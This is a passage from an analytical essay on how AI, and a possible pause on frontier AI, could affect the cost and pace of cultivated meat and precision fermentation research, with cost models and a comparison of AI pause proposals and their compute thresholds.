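Open data might still help less than its supporters hope. Results from one cell line or process often don't hold in another, as Cosenza and colleagues found when they moved from mouse to bovine cells. Moulange and McAuliffe recommend that funders pay for open data, but they admit they have limited evidence on how much the lack of data slows companies down.

### Agents and automated laboratories

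Frontier models could change this mainly by making the specialised tools easier to use. An AI agent plans a task with several steps, runs other software and adjusts the plan based on the results. A biologist might ask one in plain language to analyse last week's cultures, fit a Gaussian process and suggest the next 15 recipes. Academic groups have built platforms that connect language models to hundreds of biological tools and databases, but Moulange and McAuliffe found that the cultivated meat sector had not widely adopted them.

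Small companies have the most to gain, since large ones can already hire specialists. Some of the benefit is available from current models that can write code. Moulange and McAuliffe cite a March 2026 post by an Upside Foods employee who was leading an initiative there in "vibecoding", or getting AI to write software from instructions in ordinary language. The post is evidence that one company was trying this, but it doesn't show whether the company's chicken became cheaper as a result.

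In an automated laboratory, robots carry out experiments and AI chooses which to run next. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5, a frontier model at the time, to Ginkgo's robots and had it improve the recipe for making proteins with the machinery of broken-open cells. After several rounds and tens of thousands of reactions, the cost of making one test protein was 40% lower than in the best earlier work. The companies were reporting on their own products, and these reactions finish much faster than animal cells grow, but improving the recipe is a problem very similar to designing a culture medium.

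Automated laboratories could also ease the data shortage, because robots can produce measurements faster than any small team could. But companies would need money to use them, and cultivated meat companies are short of that too, so Moulange and McAuliffe expect fully automated laboratories to matter to the sector somewhat later than agents. In the near term, they consider it more practical for AI to propose experiments and for people to check the important decisions.

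Most of the measured gains so far came from existing specialised models that need little computing power. Frontier models add convenience and speed, and may add much more as they improve. Whether a pause would hold back this research depends on how much future progress requires frontier models.

### How much faster the whole project could go

An AI tool that speeds up one part of a project tenfold does not speed up the whole project tenfold. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

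$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}.$$

Suppose a company would need ten years to develop a product, and would spend 40% of that time on reading, planning, analysis and writing software, and 60% on growing cells, running tanks and waiting for results. If AI makes the first 40% ten times faster, those four years shrink to 0.4. The other six years remain, so the project takes 6.4 years, making it about 1.6 times faster. Even if the first 40% took no time, the company would still need six years.

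| What AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Length of a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the work, ten times faster | 1.6 | 6.4 years |
| 40% of the work, which now takes no time | 1.7 | 6 years |
| 40% ten times faster and the other 60% twice as fast | 2.9 | 3.4 years |
| All of the work, ten times faster | 10 | 1 year |

The 40% is invented. Moulange and McAuliffe say they have no good estimate of how much research time goes on work that agents could speed up. But in the Cosenza study, each full test meant waiting two days for the cells to recover from the freezer and then six days for them to grow. If the 12 batches had to run one after another, that would take 96 days, and a faster computer would save hardly any of them.

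People who expect more from AI reply that the remaining 60% is not fixed. If more capable AI only halved the time spent on physical work, the project would take 3.4 years instead of 6.4 (third row of the table), a larger gain than making all the desk work instantaneous. This scenario is closer to the one behind the roadmap post's prediction that transformative AI would solve cultivated meat.

Better predictions can cut the number of rounds, as they already do on a small scale. In one of Parsaee and colleagues' simulations, with ten recipes to a batch, Bayesian optimisation usually found the best recipe within two to six rounds, while conventional designs took at least six. At eight days a round, a laboratory that needed three rounds instead of nine would save 48 days. Robots can also test many more recipes at once. The drawback of replacing rounds with larger batches is that researchers have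 to choose every recipe in a batch before they see how any of the others turned out.

Biology can become somewhat faster. Twenty doublings, which turn one cell into about a million, take 40 days if the cells double every 48 hours and 29 days at the 34.8 hours achieved in the bovine thesis. A breakthrough could also remove a step. Some researchers are trying to engineer cells that need no growth factors, and if they succeed, nobody will have to spend years making growth factors cheaper. The formula leaves out such gains because it assumes the company does the same project faster.

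The reply is strongest for small experiments, because robots can run many more of them and models can partly replace them. It is weaker for large tanks. A digital twin might reduce the number of trial runs, but engineers need data from real tanks to find out whether they can trust it, and a company has to raise the money and build the tanks before it can collect that data.

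## Whether alternative proteins can undercut farmed meat

A company can solve the biology of cultivated meat and still make a product that few people can afford. Industry experts told Moulange and McAuliffe that cultivated meat must cost no more than conventional meat, because shoppers will not keep paying extra for it. The price of conventional meat may also fall, since farmers and slaughterhouses use AI too.

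### How analysts price a factory that does not exist

Nobody has yet run a cultivated meat factory on the scale of the meat industry, so analysts design one on paper. In a techno-economic analysis they choose the tanks, work out how much the cells need and how fast they grow, and price everything. The basic sum is

$$\text{cost per kilogram} = \frac{r \times K + O}{Q},$$

where *K* is the cost of building the factory, *O* the yearly running cost and *Q* the number of kilograms it produces a year. The factory also has to repay its investors, so *r* is the share of the building cost that it must earn back each year:

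$$r = \frac{i}{1-(1+i)^{-n}}.$$

Here *i* is the interest rate and *n* is the number of years investors will wait. At 7.5% interest, *r* is about 15% if they wait ten years and 8.5% if they wait 30.

The amount of medium a factory needs depends on cell density, the weight of cells in each litre. At 50 grams per litre, a kilogram of cells takes 20 litres of medium, which costs $20 at a dollar a litre. At 100 grams per litre, it takes half as much. But *Workshop* (2026), The Unjournal's guide to these costs, points out that denser cultures need richer medium, so an analyst who assumes both very cheap medium and very dense cells may be counting the same saving twice.

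Keeping production sterile makes tanks, buildings and cleaning more expensive. Bacteria multiply much faster than animal cells, and a single contamination can ruin a whole batch. The Unjournal cites a 2024 survey in which cultivated meat companies lost 11.2% of their batches to microbes, and 19.5% at commercial scale, compared with about 3.2% at commercial drug plants. If a lost batch costs as much as a good one, losing 19.5% of batches raises the cost of the remaining meat by 24%.

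### From $437,000 a kilogram to less than $10

The most influential analysis is Humbird's *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (2021), which Open Philanthropy funded. Humbird imagined an industry that makes 100,000 tonnes of cells a year and designed one factory with 24 main tanks of 20,000 litres each. The factory would cost $328 million and produce 6,800 tonnes a year at $37 a kilogram. The product would be a wet mass of cells, suitable for mince or nuggets but not for steak.

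| Cost item | Dollars per kilogram | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Amino acids and other nutrients | 19 | A cheap substitute made from soy, larger suppliers |
| Growth factors | 3 | Better design, bulk production |
| Tanks | 4 | Simpler designs, cheap construction and capital |
| Buildings | 3 | Cheap construction and capital |
| Other equipment | 5 | Cheap construction and capital |
| Energy and other utilities | 1 | Cheap energy |
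| Labour | 1 | Automation |
| Filters and other consumables | 1 | Simpler processes, larger suppliers |

Most of the AI tools in use or under discussion would help reduce the costs at the top of the table. The cost of growth factors falls to $3 once they are made by the tonne. Amino acids are harder to save on because the cells turn them into protein. Humbird's main hope was soy hydrolysate, which is soy protein that enzymes have broken down into amino acids. It would cut the total to $22, but when he wrote, nobody had a hydrolysate that could feed cells without supplements.

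The $37 estimate is already based on much better cells than those found in nature. In Humbird's simulation, ordinary cells poisoned themselves with ammonia at a density of 7 grams per litre, so he assumed engineers had given them a more efficient metabolism, which let them reach 110. Above 20,000 litres, carbon dioxide builds up and limits cell density, so bigger tanks eventually stop saving money. He also tested perfusion, in which fresh medium flows through the tank continuously while a filter holds the cells back. The cells grew denser, but the small tanks and expensive filters raised the cost to $51.

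Humbird set $25 a kilogram as the highest cost at which cell mass could still be affordable as an occasional food. Processing, distribution and profit would raise the shop price to at least $50 a kilogram. Cultivated meat that met his standard would therefore still be far more expensive than ordinary chicken.

Rethink Priorities' *Cultured meat* compares a longer version of Humbird's analysis with two other early studies, which reached very different figures. Risner and colleagues (2020) put the cost at $437,000 a kilogram with the technology of the time and $1.95 if nearly every technical problem were solved. They left out the cost of every part of the factory except the main tanks, and intended the lower figure to test what competing with beef would require.

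The consultancy CE Delft, whose study GFI funded, argued in 2021 that a series of improvements could bring the price of cultivated meat close to that of conventional meat by 2030. It assumed food-grade tanks instead of pharmaceutical ones, and investors willing to wait 30 years to get their money back. The longer wait alone would save about $3 a kilogram at the factory Humbird modelled. CE Delft also assumed 200 million cells per millilitre, each with a volume of 5,000 cubic micrometres. That many cells of that size would fill the whole millilitre and leave no room for liquid. Rethink Priorities noticed this, and one of its two reviewers went from optimistic to broadly pessimistic after reading the three studies.

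Costs have since fallen, so parts of the 2021 debate are out of date. A 2024 study by authors affiliated with the company Believer Meats put cultivated chicken at $6.20 a pound ($13.67 a kilogram), using medium at 63 cents a litre. But *Meating the moment* notes that this was for a mixture of cells and plant ingredients made at scale. If half the product were plant material at $3 a kilogram, the cells alone would cost about $24 a kilogram.

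Companies claim even lower costs. The Unjournal cites a 2025 report by the investment firm Lever VC in which companies make cell mass for $10 to $15 a kilogram, and a few for less than $10. Nobody independent has verified these numbers, and Lever VC invests in the industry. *Nutritional, Ethical and Ecological Aspects of Cultured Meat* repeats a figure of $3.43 a pound, or about $7.60 a kilogram, for production using medium that costs 20 cents a litre.

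The lowest claimed cost for medium is Clever Carnivore's 7 cents a litre. On Humbird's assumptions, a kilogram of cells contains about 210 grams of protein. If growing that kilogram took ten litres, the medium would cost 70 cents. That would cover the protein only if amino acids cost no more than about $3.30 a kilogram. This is possible with something like soy hydrolysate, which Humbird priced at $2, but not with the purified amino acids used in his $37 estimate. The claim implies that the company has found a cheap source of amino acids or uses less medium than most.

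| Analysis or claim | What it prices | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Risner and colleagues, 2020 | Cells, main tanks only | 437,000, or 1.95 with nearly every problem solved |
| Humbird, 2021 | Cells, whole factory | 37, or 22 with soy hydrolysate |
| CE Delft, 2021 | Cells, whole factory | Close to conventional meat by 2030 |
| Believer Meats study, 2024 | Mixture of cells and plants | 13.67 |
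| Lever VC, 2025 | Cells, companies' own claims | 10 to 15, a few below 10 |

Rethink Priorities assumed a wholesale price of $2.50 to $8 for conventional meat. If the best claims are true, cultivated meat is close to the top of that range. But *Decoding cultured meat manufacturing*, a more recent model of a complete factory, warns that earlier assessments paid too little attention to cleaning, sterilisation and turning cells into food. The costs of these steps are easy to miss in a small plant that runs for a few weeks.

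Other critics think Humbird was too pessimistic because he considered only stirred tanks. GFI's *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis* praises the work but says such tanks may not represent the full range of possible methods. In *Is Cultivated Meat For Real?*, Yaman, who spent several years in the industry, suggests growing cells on a fixed surface while liquid flows past, much as blood flows through an animal, so that the cells could pack together as tightly as in real tissue. He also suggests enlarging each cell after it has stopped dividing, especially fat cells, which need fewer amino acids. He argues that an analysis can show that one route is affordable but cannot rule out routes nobody has thought of. He concedes that hardly anyone has experience of running such systems at scale.

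### Who would build the tanks

Even a cheap process would need a lot of bioreactor capacity. Moulange and McAuliffe cite an estimate that supplying about 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's current bioreactor capacity.

The estimate comes from McKinsey's *Cultivated meat* (2021), which assumed that cultivated meat would become a $25 billion market by 2030, selling 1.5 million tonnes a year out of a total of 531 million. McKinsey calculated that this would need 220 to 440 million litres of capacity. Drug makers had only 10 to 20 million litres, so the industry would need 11 to 44 times as much. The capacity figure comes from a McKinsey database, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

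The range also depends on how much meat a tank can make. McKinsey's numbers imply 3.4 to 6.8 kilograms per litre of capacity each year, whereas Humbird's factory makes about 10.5. At Humbird's rate, the same 1.5 million tonnes, or 0.3% of the market, would need 143 million litres. That is less than at McKinsey's rates, but still seven to 14 times the drug industry's capacity. It would take about 220 of Humbird's factories, at a total cost of $72 billion. Supplying a tenth of the market would take 7,800 factories and cost $2.6 trillion.

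Tanks have become cheaper since then. The pet food company Meatly has tested a 320-litre bioreactor that cost £12,500, while a typical one can cost £250,000. Vow, an Australian company, built a 20,000-litre tank for under $1 million with the help of former SpaceX engineers. Humbird had allowed $1.5 million for a tank of that size, including pipes, instruments and installation, so Vow's saving is smaller against his estimate than against catalogue prices. Tanks also account for only $4 of the $37 he estimated, so companies would have to make the surrounding factory cheaper too.

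Believer Meats announced a $123 million plant in North Carolina, according to Yaman, and Moulange and McAuliffe put its capacity at 12,000 tonnes a year. That works out to about $10 per kilogram of annual capacity, compared with $48 in Humbird's design, though the tonnage may include plant ingredients. The company obtained the American approvals it needed and built the plant, but it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after allegedly leaving $34 million in construction bills unpaid, and it has ceased operations. SCiFi Foods, whose cell lines GFI bought, had already closed.

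Investors were leaving well before that. Moulange and McAuliffe give the annual totals:

| Year | Investment in cultivated meat |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about $1 billion |
| 2022 | $922 million |
| 2023 | $226 million |
| 2024 | $139 million |
| 2025 | $74 million |

Some of the fall was a return to normal after 2021, when low interest rates produced a record year for venture capital. But between 2022 and 2023, investment in cultivated meat fell by 75%, compared with about 48% for food and farming technology and 35% for venture capital as a whole. Investors seem to have lost confidence in cultivated meat in particular. All the money they invested in the sector in 2025, the latest full year, would have paid for less than a quarter of one Humbird factory.

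Yaman compares cultivated meat to solar power, which took decades and hundreds of billions of dollars to become cheap. Solar companies survived the early years by selling panels for satellites and remote places where no other power was available. He expects cultivated meat companies to do the same with hybrid products, in which a small amount of cultivated fat or muscle improves the taste of plant-based meat. Pet food is another possible early market. AI could help cultivated meat companies survive with fewer employees and fewer failed experiments, but it cannot build their factories, and AI companies compete with them for the same investors.

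### Precision fermentation is a different business

Precision fermentation avoids several of these problems because microbes are much easier to grow than animal cells. They double in 20 minutes to three hours, compared with 24 to 48 hours for animal cells, and tolerate harder stirring. Humbird modelled yeast with the slow growth, small tanks and limited oxygen supply of animal cell culture. According to Rethink Priorities, this yeast would still cost only $3.87 a kilogram. Animal cells cost more than that mostly because they need purer nutrients and stricter hygiene.

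The product is also an ingredient rather than a whole food. A company that makes milk protein sells a powder, and someone else adds the fat, sugar and water. The price therefore depends heavily on how much of the protein the company can extract from each batch and how many tonnes it sells. Humbird fitted a line to the prices of medicines and industrial enzymes that microbes and cultured cells already make:

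$$\log_{10}(\text{price per kilogram}) = 4.90 - 0.861\,\log_{10}(\text{tonnes per year}).$$

On this line, a protein costs about $207 a kilogram at 1,000 tonnes a year, $29 at 10,000 tonnes and $4 at 100,000 tonnes. Milk is a little over 3% protein, so the protein for a litre would cost about 95 cents at 10,000 tonnes and 13 cents at 100,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because proteins that are easy to make also tend to sell in large amounts. A bigger factory alone will not make a food protein cheap if microbes produce it poorly.

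Precision fermentation could therefore compete in some foods long before cultivated meat does. It also helps cultivated meat, because microbes can make the growth factors. But Moulange and McAuliffe point out that the two industries may compete with each other, and with drug makers, for the same engineers and steel tanks. If precision fermentation mostly replaces milk, it also spares fewer animals than its sales might suggest, because one cow produces thousands of litres a year. Replacing egg protein would spare more.

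### How AI could make farmed meat cheaper

Precision livestock farming monitors animals with cameras, microphones and other sensors, and uses software to interpret the results. Farmers can lose fewer animals by noticing disease early, and can track each pig's weight to stop feeding it at the most profitable moment. In his Open Philanthropy newsletter, Bollard mentions an IBM system that does this for pigs. He also reports that Microsoft's Smartfarm helped a shrimp producer raise output per acre by 50%, presumably by crowding the shrimp more closely.

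A 50% rise in output per acre does not mean a 50% fall in cost, because the extra shrimp need feed, which is the largest expense for most farmed animals. Suppose that feed makes up 65% of a chicken farm's costs and labour 5%. If AI reduced feed use by 5% and labour by 30%, total costs would fall by less than 5%. That saving would be useful to a meat company, but it is small compared with the changes that cultivated meat needs.

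Breeding can lower costs further because the gains accumulate from one generation to the next. Breeders estimate yearly progress as

$$\text{gain per year} = \frac{i \times a \times \sigma}{L},$$

where *i* now measures how strictly they select the parents, *a* how accurately they can judge an animal's genes, σ how much the trait varies genetically, and *L* the length of a generation. Cameras and AI can measure growth or gait in far more birds than people could, which mainly improves *a*. If it rose from 0.5 to 0.6, progress would be 20% faster. Bollard fears that breeders will use this to make chickens grow even faster than their fragile bodies can support.

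AI can help slaughterhouses save labour and waste less meat. The food company Cargill uses cameras and AI on its processing lines to spot meat left on the bone. A plant that recovers 1% more meat from each carcass needs about 1% fewer animals for the same output. This helps animals a little, unless the resulting lower price leads people to eat more meat.

### Whether monitoring makes animals better off

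Some of the same technology could reduce suffering. Bollard lists AudioT, which detects chickens' distress calls and warns farmers of disease or crushing, and Smartguard, which prompts a sow to move when she is about to crush her piglets. Farmers have a reason to buy these tools because they protect income as well as animals.

Farmers have no financial reason to reduce suffering that costs them nothing. Sensors can detect that hens are crowded or that a fast-growing bird is in pain, but more space and slower growth cost money. Bollard doubts that an industry too stingy to install air conditioning or fire sprinklers will pay for sensors just to help its animals, and he sees many more AI tools for productivity than for welfare.

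Better monitoring could also remove a limit on crowding. Disease spreads quickly in a packed shed, which gives farmers some reason to leave space. If sensors catch outbreaks early, farmers can pack in more animals. If monitoring reduced each animal's suffering by 10% but let farms keep 15% more animals, total suffering would rise by about 3.5%. Whether this happens depends on the rules and on who sees the data. A farmer with a private system can use it to decide how much the animals can bear. Inspectors could enforce a standard with a system like AI4Animals, which monitors how people treat animals in Dutch slaughterhouses.

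### A race between two falling prices

Moulange and McAuliffe call AI's net effect on the displacement of farmed meat ambiguous. Conventional producers can use the same AI tools as cultivated meat start-ups, and have far more data, money and equipment. But Moulange and McAuliffe suspect that AI helps cultivated meat more, because cultivated meat has more unsolved problems of the kind AI is good at, while farmers have already made most of the easy improvements. They make an exception for fish farming and for species that nobody yet farms profitably, where AI may still solve large problems. This exception matters because such farms could hold very large numbers of small animals.

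A simple model shows when a lead in one product's progress is enough. Let cultivated meat start at a price *C* and fall at a continuous rate *c* each year, while farmed meat starts at a price *F* and falls at a rate *g*. The prices meet after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/F)}{c-g}$$

years. Suppose that cultivated meat starts at $20 a kilogram and farmed meat at $4.

| Yearly fall, cultivated meat | Yearly fall, farmed meat | Years until the prices meet |
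|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18 |
| 20% | 2% | 9 |
| 10% | 5% | 32 |
| 20% | 10% | 16 |

If AI doubles the rate at which both farmed and cultivated meat get cheaper, cultivated meat matches farmed meat's price in half the time, which is still good for animals. AI delays that point only if it adds more percentage points to the annual fall in farmed meat's price than to the annual fall in cultivated meat's. That seems unlikely for chicken, because breeders have already been improving chickens for decades. The greater danger is that cultivated meat stops getting cheaper. If its cost cannot fall below $8, reaching $8 sooner won't help it match the price of farmed meat at $4.

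### People may eat more meat before they eat less

AI could also raise demand for meat by making people richer. According to a projection in *Exploring cost reduction strategies for serum free media development*, people will eat 10 to 15% more poultry, pork, beef and lamb in 2032 than in 2023. Rapid economic growth could add to that, especially in countries where many people cannot afford all the meat they want. Moulange and McAuliffe consider the effect of higher incomes uncertain, since richer people might buy more premium cultivated meat or more premium farmed meat.

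The income elasticity of meat is roughly the percentage by which people's consumption of it rises when their income rises by 1%. If that elasticity is 0.3 and AI makes people 50% richer, they would eat about 13% more meat (1.5^0.3 = 1.13). With 88 billion land animals killed a year, that would mean more than 11 billion additional animals killed each year until alternatives arrive.

This reduces the harm that a pause does to animals, because a pause would also delay the growth. Let *b* be the share by which AI-driven growth raises meat eating. As before, *p* is the chance that AI delivers competitive alternatives and *s* the share of animal products that they displace. If a pause delays both the growth and the alternatives by *d* years, the expected number of additional animals killed is

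$$d \times N \times \left[\,p \times s \times (1+b) - b\,\right].$$

In the running example, *p* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.5. The result falls to zero when *b* is about 0.11, so an 11% rise in meat eating would cancel the expected toll of 12.8 billion animals. A larger rise would make the pause good for farmed animals while it lasted. For an optimist who puts the product of *p* and *s* at 32%, the rise would have to exceed 47%. A smaller rise would be enough if the pause held back economic growth for longer than it held back alternatives.

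The elasticity of 0.3 is only an illustration, and people who already eat as much meat as they want may not eat more when they become richer. But the example pause looked harmful partly because the calculation assumed that AI would not change demand for meat.

### Cheap factories and the limits of a chicken

The roadmap post predicted that an AI-driven boom would make energy and construction cheap, and Bollard expects animals' biology to limit how far farmers can keep up. As a rough test, if tanks, buildings, other equipment, energy and labour all became free, the cost in Humbird's $22 version, which uses soy hydrolysate, would fall by $14 to about $8 a kilogram, the top of the wholesale range for conventional meat. If cells also no longer needed growth factors, it would fall to about $5. If construction, energy and labour only halved in cost, the $22 would fall to $15. Cheap energy by itself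 saves just $1 in Humbird's model, although *Scaling Cultured Meat*, a 2025 review, reports concern that industrial production may need more energy than animals do.

Most of the remaining cost is nutrients. Cultured cells waste less feed than chickens do, but an estimate based on Humbird's prices suggests that processing their feed costs more than this efficiency saves. Humbird priced soybean meal at 33 cents a kilogram. The meal is 48% protein, so its protein costs about 69 cents a kilogram. A chicken turns only a third of the protein it eats into meat, so each kilogram of protein in the meat takes about $2.10 of feed protein. Cultured cells cannot digest soybean meal, so producers must first break it down into a mixture that costs about $2 a kilogram. Humbird's cells need roughly 1.36 kilograms of this mixture to make a kilogram of protein, which comes to about $2.70.

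Cultivated meat could therefore cost a third as much as chicken only if processing also became almost free. An automated economy might achieve this, because the raw material is cheap and enzymes do most of the processing. But it would also make chickens' soy and sheds cheaper. Cultivated meat may then undercut beef, which costs more to produce, well before it undercuts chicken, and most of the slaughter would continue in the meantime.

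## What a pause would stop and what it would leave running

The running example used a placeholder of 0.3 for pass-through, the share of a delay in frontier AI that becomes a delay in alternative proteins. A better estimate depends on what a pause would forbid. People who want a pause worry mainly about large, general models, but most of the measured gains in alternative protein research came from small, specialised ones. A pause might therefore still allow most of the useful tools.

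### What four proposals would bar

PauseAI has revised its proposal several times. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) wanted a treaty to bar developers from training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless they could guarantee the systems' safety. A system would count as more powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), or if people expected it to be more capable. A few months later, PauseAI (2025) asked for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". The group now wants a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development.

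The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of PauseAI's figure, and further training of existing models above 10²³. Anyone planning a run above 10²² would have to show officials the code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

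They would also control chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats these limits.

The superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much shorter. AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence but specify no limit on computing.

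"Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of July 2026 signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not ask for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this allowed people to sign even if they doubt that it is time to slow down. The letter could delay alternative proteins only if governments later used the tools it requests.

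| Proposal | What it would bar | Threshold | Exemptions | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, 2024 version | Training general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | 10²⁵ operations, 10¹² parameters or greater expected abilities | Narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer | People know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, research towards superintelligence, unmonitored chip clusters | 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | Any that officials grant | No fixed test; alignment research with a long record of success is one suggestion |
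| Superintelligence statement | Developing superintelligence | None | None stated | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing | None | None | None |

None of these proposals has an end date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds it unclear what conditions should determine when governments relax such limits. Scher and colleagues say a halt might last decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. World leaders, they add, may also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the limits. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be impossible, in which case it would never allow such systems to be trained. An advocate willing to accept a five-year delay for animals should therefore consider the effects of a much longer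 one.

### Why a limit on computing can catch a protein model

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For most large models, a good approximation is

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times M \times U,$$

where *M* is the number of parameters and *U* is the number of tokens, or pieces of data, that the model processes during training. For each token, a parameter requires about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it.

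In a language model, a token is usually a word or part of one. In a protein model it is typically an amino acid, and in a genome model it can be a single letter of DNA. The number of operations is calculated the same way for all of them, so a limit based only on that number applies to specialised models as well as chatbots. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

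Some biological models are now large enough for this to matter. ESM3, which generates proteins, comes from the company EvolutionaryScale. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters in its largest version and processed about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The approximation gives

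$$6 \times (40 \times 10^{9}) \times (9.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{24}.$$

AlphaFold 2 took far less computation to train. DeepMind used 128 cores of Google's AI chips for about 11 days, which comes to fewer than 10²² operations even if the chips ran at full speed.

| Model | Training compute | Needs approval under MIRI's treaty (above 10²²)? | Above MIRI's ban (10²⁴)? | Share of PauseAI's 2024 limit (10²⁵) |
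|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Less than 10²² | No | No | Less than 0.1% |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes, by 7% | 11% |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes, by a factor of 2.2 | 22% |

The answers in the table apply to a new model of the same size. ESM3 and Evo 2 already exist, and Evo 2's developers have published its parameters, so laboratories could go on using it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MIRI set its limit just below models of that kind, and the largest biological models happen to be about the same size.

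The tools that have helped most with culture medium fall far below all of these limits. Fitting a Gaussian process to 190 recipes, the number in the Cosenza study, takes a few million operations. A million such fits would use less than a billionth of the computation at which MIRI would require approval.

Developers could also improve specialised models without making them larger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of language-model ability by a factor of three each year. If biological models improved equally fast, after five years developers could do with 10²⁴ operations what would now take 243 times as many. But progress would probably be slower, because biological models use many methods developed for language models, and MIRI's proposal would restrict research into better ways to train general systems.

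### Whether the exemptions would help food companies

PauseAI clearly intends to spare most specialised tools. Its 2024 proposal does not target narrow AI, and PauseAI says on its page about how a pause might fail that it would ban "only the largest, general models". However, under the 2024 proposal, new training runs above a certain size, with one billion parameters as an example, would also need approval from an international agency, and narrow models are not explicitly exempt. ESM3 and Evo 2 have many more parameters than that, so a similar model might need a permit even though the ban did not apply to it.

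MIRI would encourage research on specific applications. Scher and colleagues list drug discovery, materials science and robotics for specific tasks, and leave room for other specialised uses, which could include food. The limits on training would still apply, so the developers of a protein model would need an exemption from the treaty's technical body to train it with more than 10²⁴ operations.

MIRI includes medical technology among its examples for such an exemption, so developers of a large protein model for medicine would have a good chance of getting one, and food researchers could then use the model. Developers of a model for cultivated meat would have a weaker case. The head of the technical body could exempt their model as safe, but either the United States or China could veto the decision, and an American government that wanted to protect farmers would have a reason to veto it.

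For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, MIRI would allow only techniques on an approved list. Evo 2's design differs from that of most large language models, and developers of an equally new model might have to wait for officials to add its methods to the list. Companies would also have to let inspectors see all their training data. Inspectors could not take the data away, but that might not reassure companies in a secretive industry.

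Few food companies would train anything that large. Adapting an existing model with 100 billion parameters to a company's own experiments, using ten billion tokens of data, would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the level that needs approval. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100 chips could do it in less than five days, and a company could keep that many without monitoring. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

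Companies could also keep using existing general models. Scher and colleagues do not count writing new prompts as training, because a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Developers could therefore keep finding better ways to use these models to plan experiments or operate laboratory software.

This assumes that governments still consider the existing models safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that using the models of the time could, alone, greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that more capable models would require controls on use as well as training. Companies have released far stronger models since then, so a treaty signed now might restrict some systems that laboratories already rely on. Laboratories can lose access even without a pause. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos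 5 models unavailable for several weeks.

### Separate rules because of biological weapons

Governments may restrict biological models even if they never agree to a pause. A model that helps researchers design useful proteins might also help somebody design a toxin or make a virus more dangerous. An American executive order of October 2023 therefore set the reporting threshold at 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with 10²⁶ for other models. The largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 would both have been above the lower threshold. The order required companies to report such models but did not ban them, and the government revoked it in January 2025.

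Other proposals deal with training data or public access to models. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to agree on standards for models with publicly available parameters, partly to reduce the risk of biological weapons.

A restriction on virus data would do little harm to people designing growth factors or milk proteins. A ban on publishing the parameters of biological models would be more serious, because small companies and university laboratories depend on free tools. But governments could adopt either rule without a pause, so a delay caused by these rules should not count against a pause.

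### How much of a short pause would reach alternative proteins

No experiment can measure pass-through directly, but it is possible to see what it depends on. Suppose a pause lasts *D* years and AI progress then resumes where it left off. During the pause, researchers continue at speed *v*, using the tools they are allowed to use. By the end of the project, improved AI would have let them work at a higher speed, *w*. The work they do during the pause would have taken *D* × *v*/*w* years at that later speed, so they finish late by *D* minus that amount. Pass-through is therefore

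$$f = 1 - \frac{v}{w}.$$

For example, if researchers would eventually work twice as fast as they do during the pause, a five-year pause delays them by two and a half years, so pass-through is 0.5. This calculation holds only for pauses that are short compared with the whole project.

The earlier calculations of how much AI might speed up research give three values for *w*, where 1 is the speed without AI: 1.6 if AI speeds up only desk work, 2.9 if it also doubles the speed of physical work, and 10 if it speeds up everything tenfold.

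The speed during the pause depends on what governments restrict. The values of *v* here are judgements:

- If people can keep using existing models and governments bar only larger ones, laboratories lose nothing they have and can learn to use it better. This gives a speed of 1.3.
- If specialised models are exempt, developers can also build larger and better protein models. This gives a speed of 1.5.
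- If governments restrict chips and all large training runs, laboratories keep their small tools but face permits, inspections and perhaps the loss of some general models. This gives a speed of 1.1.

| What governments restrict | Pass-through if AI speeds up desk work only | If it also doubles the speed of physical work | If it speeds up everything tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models of every kind | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
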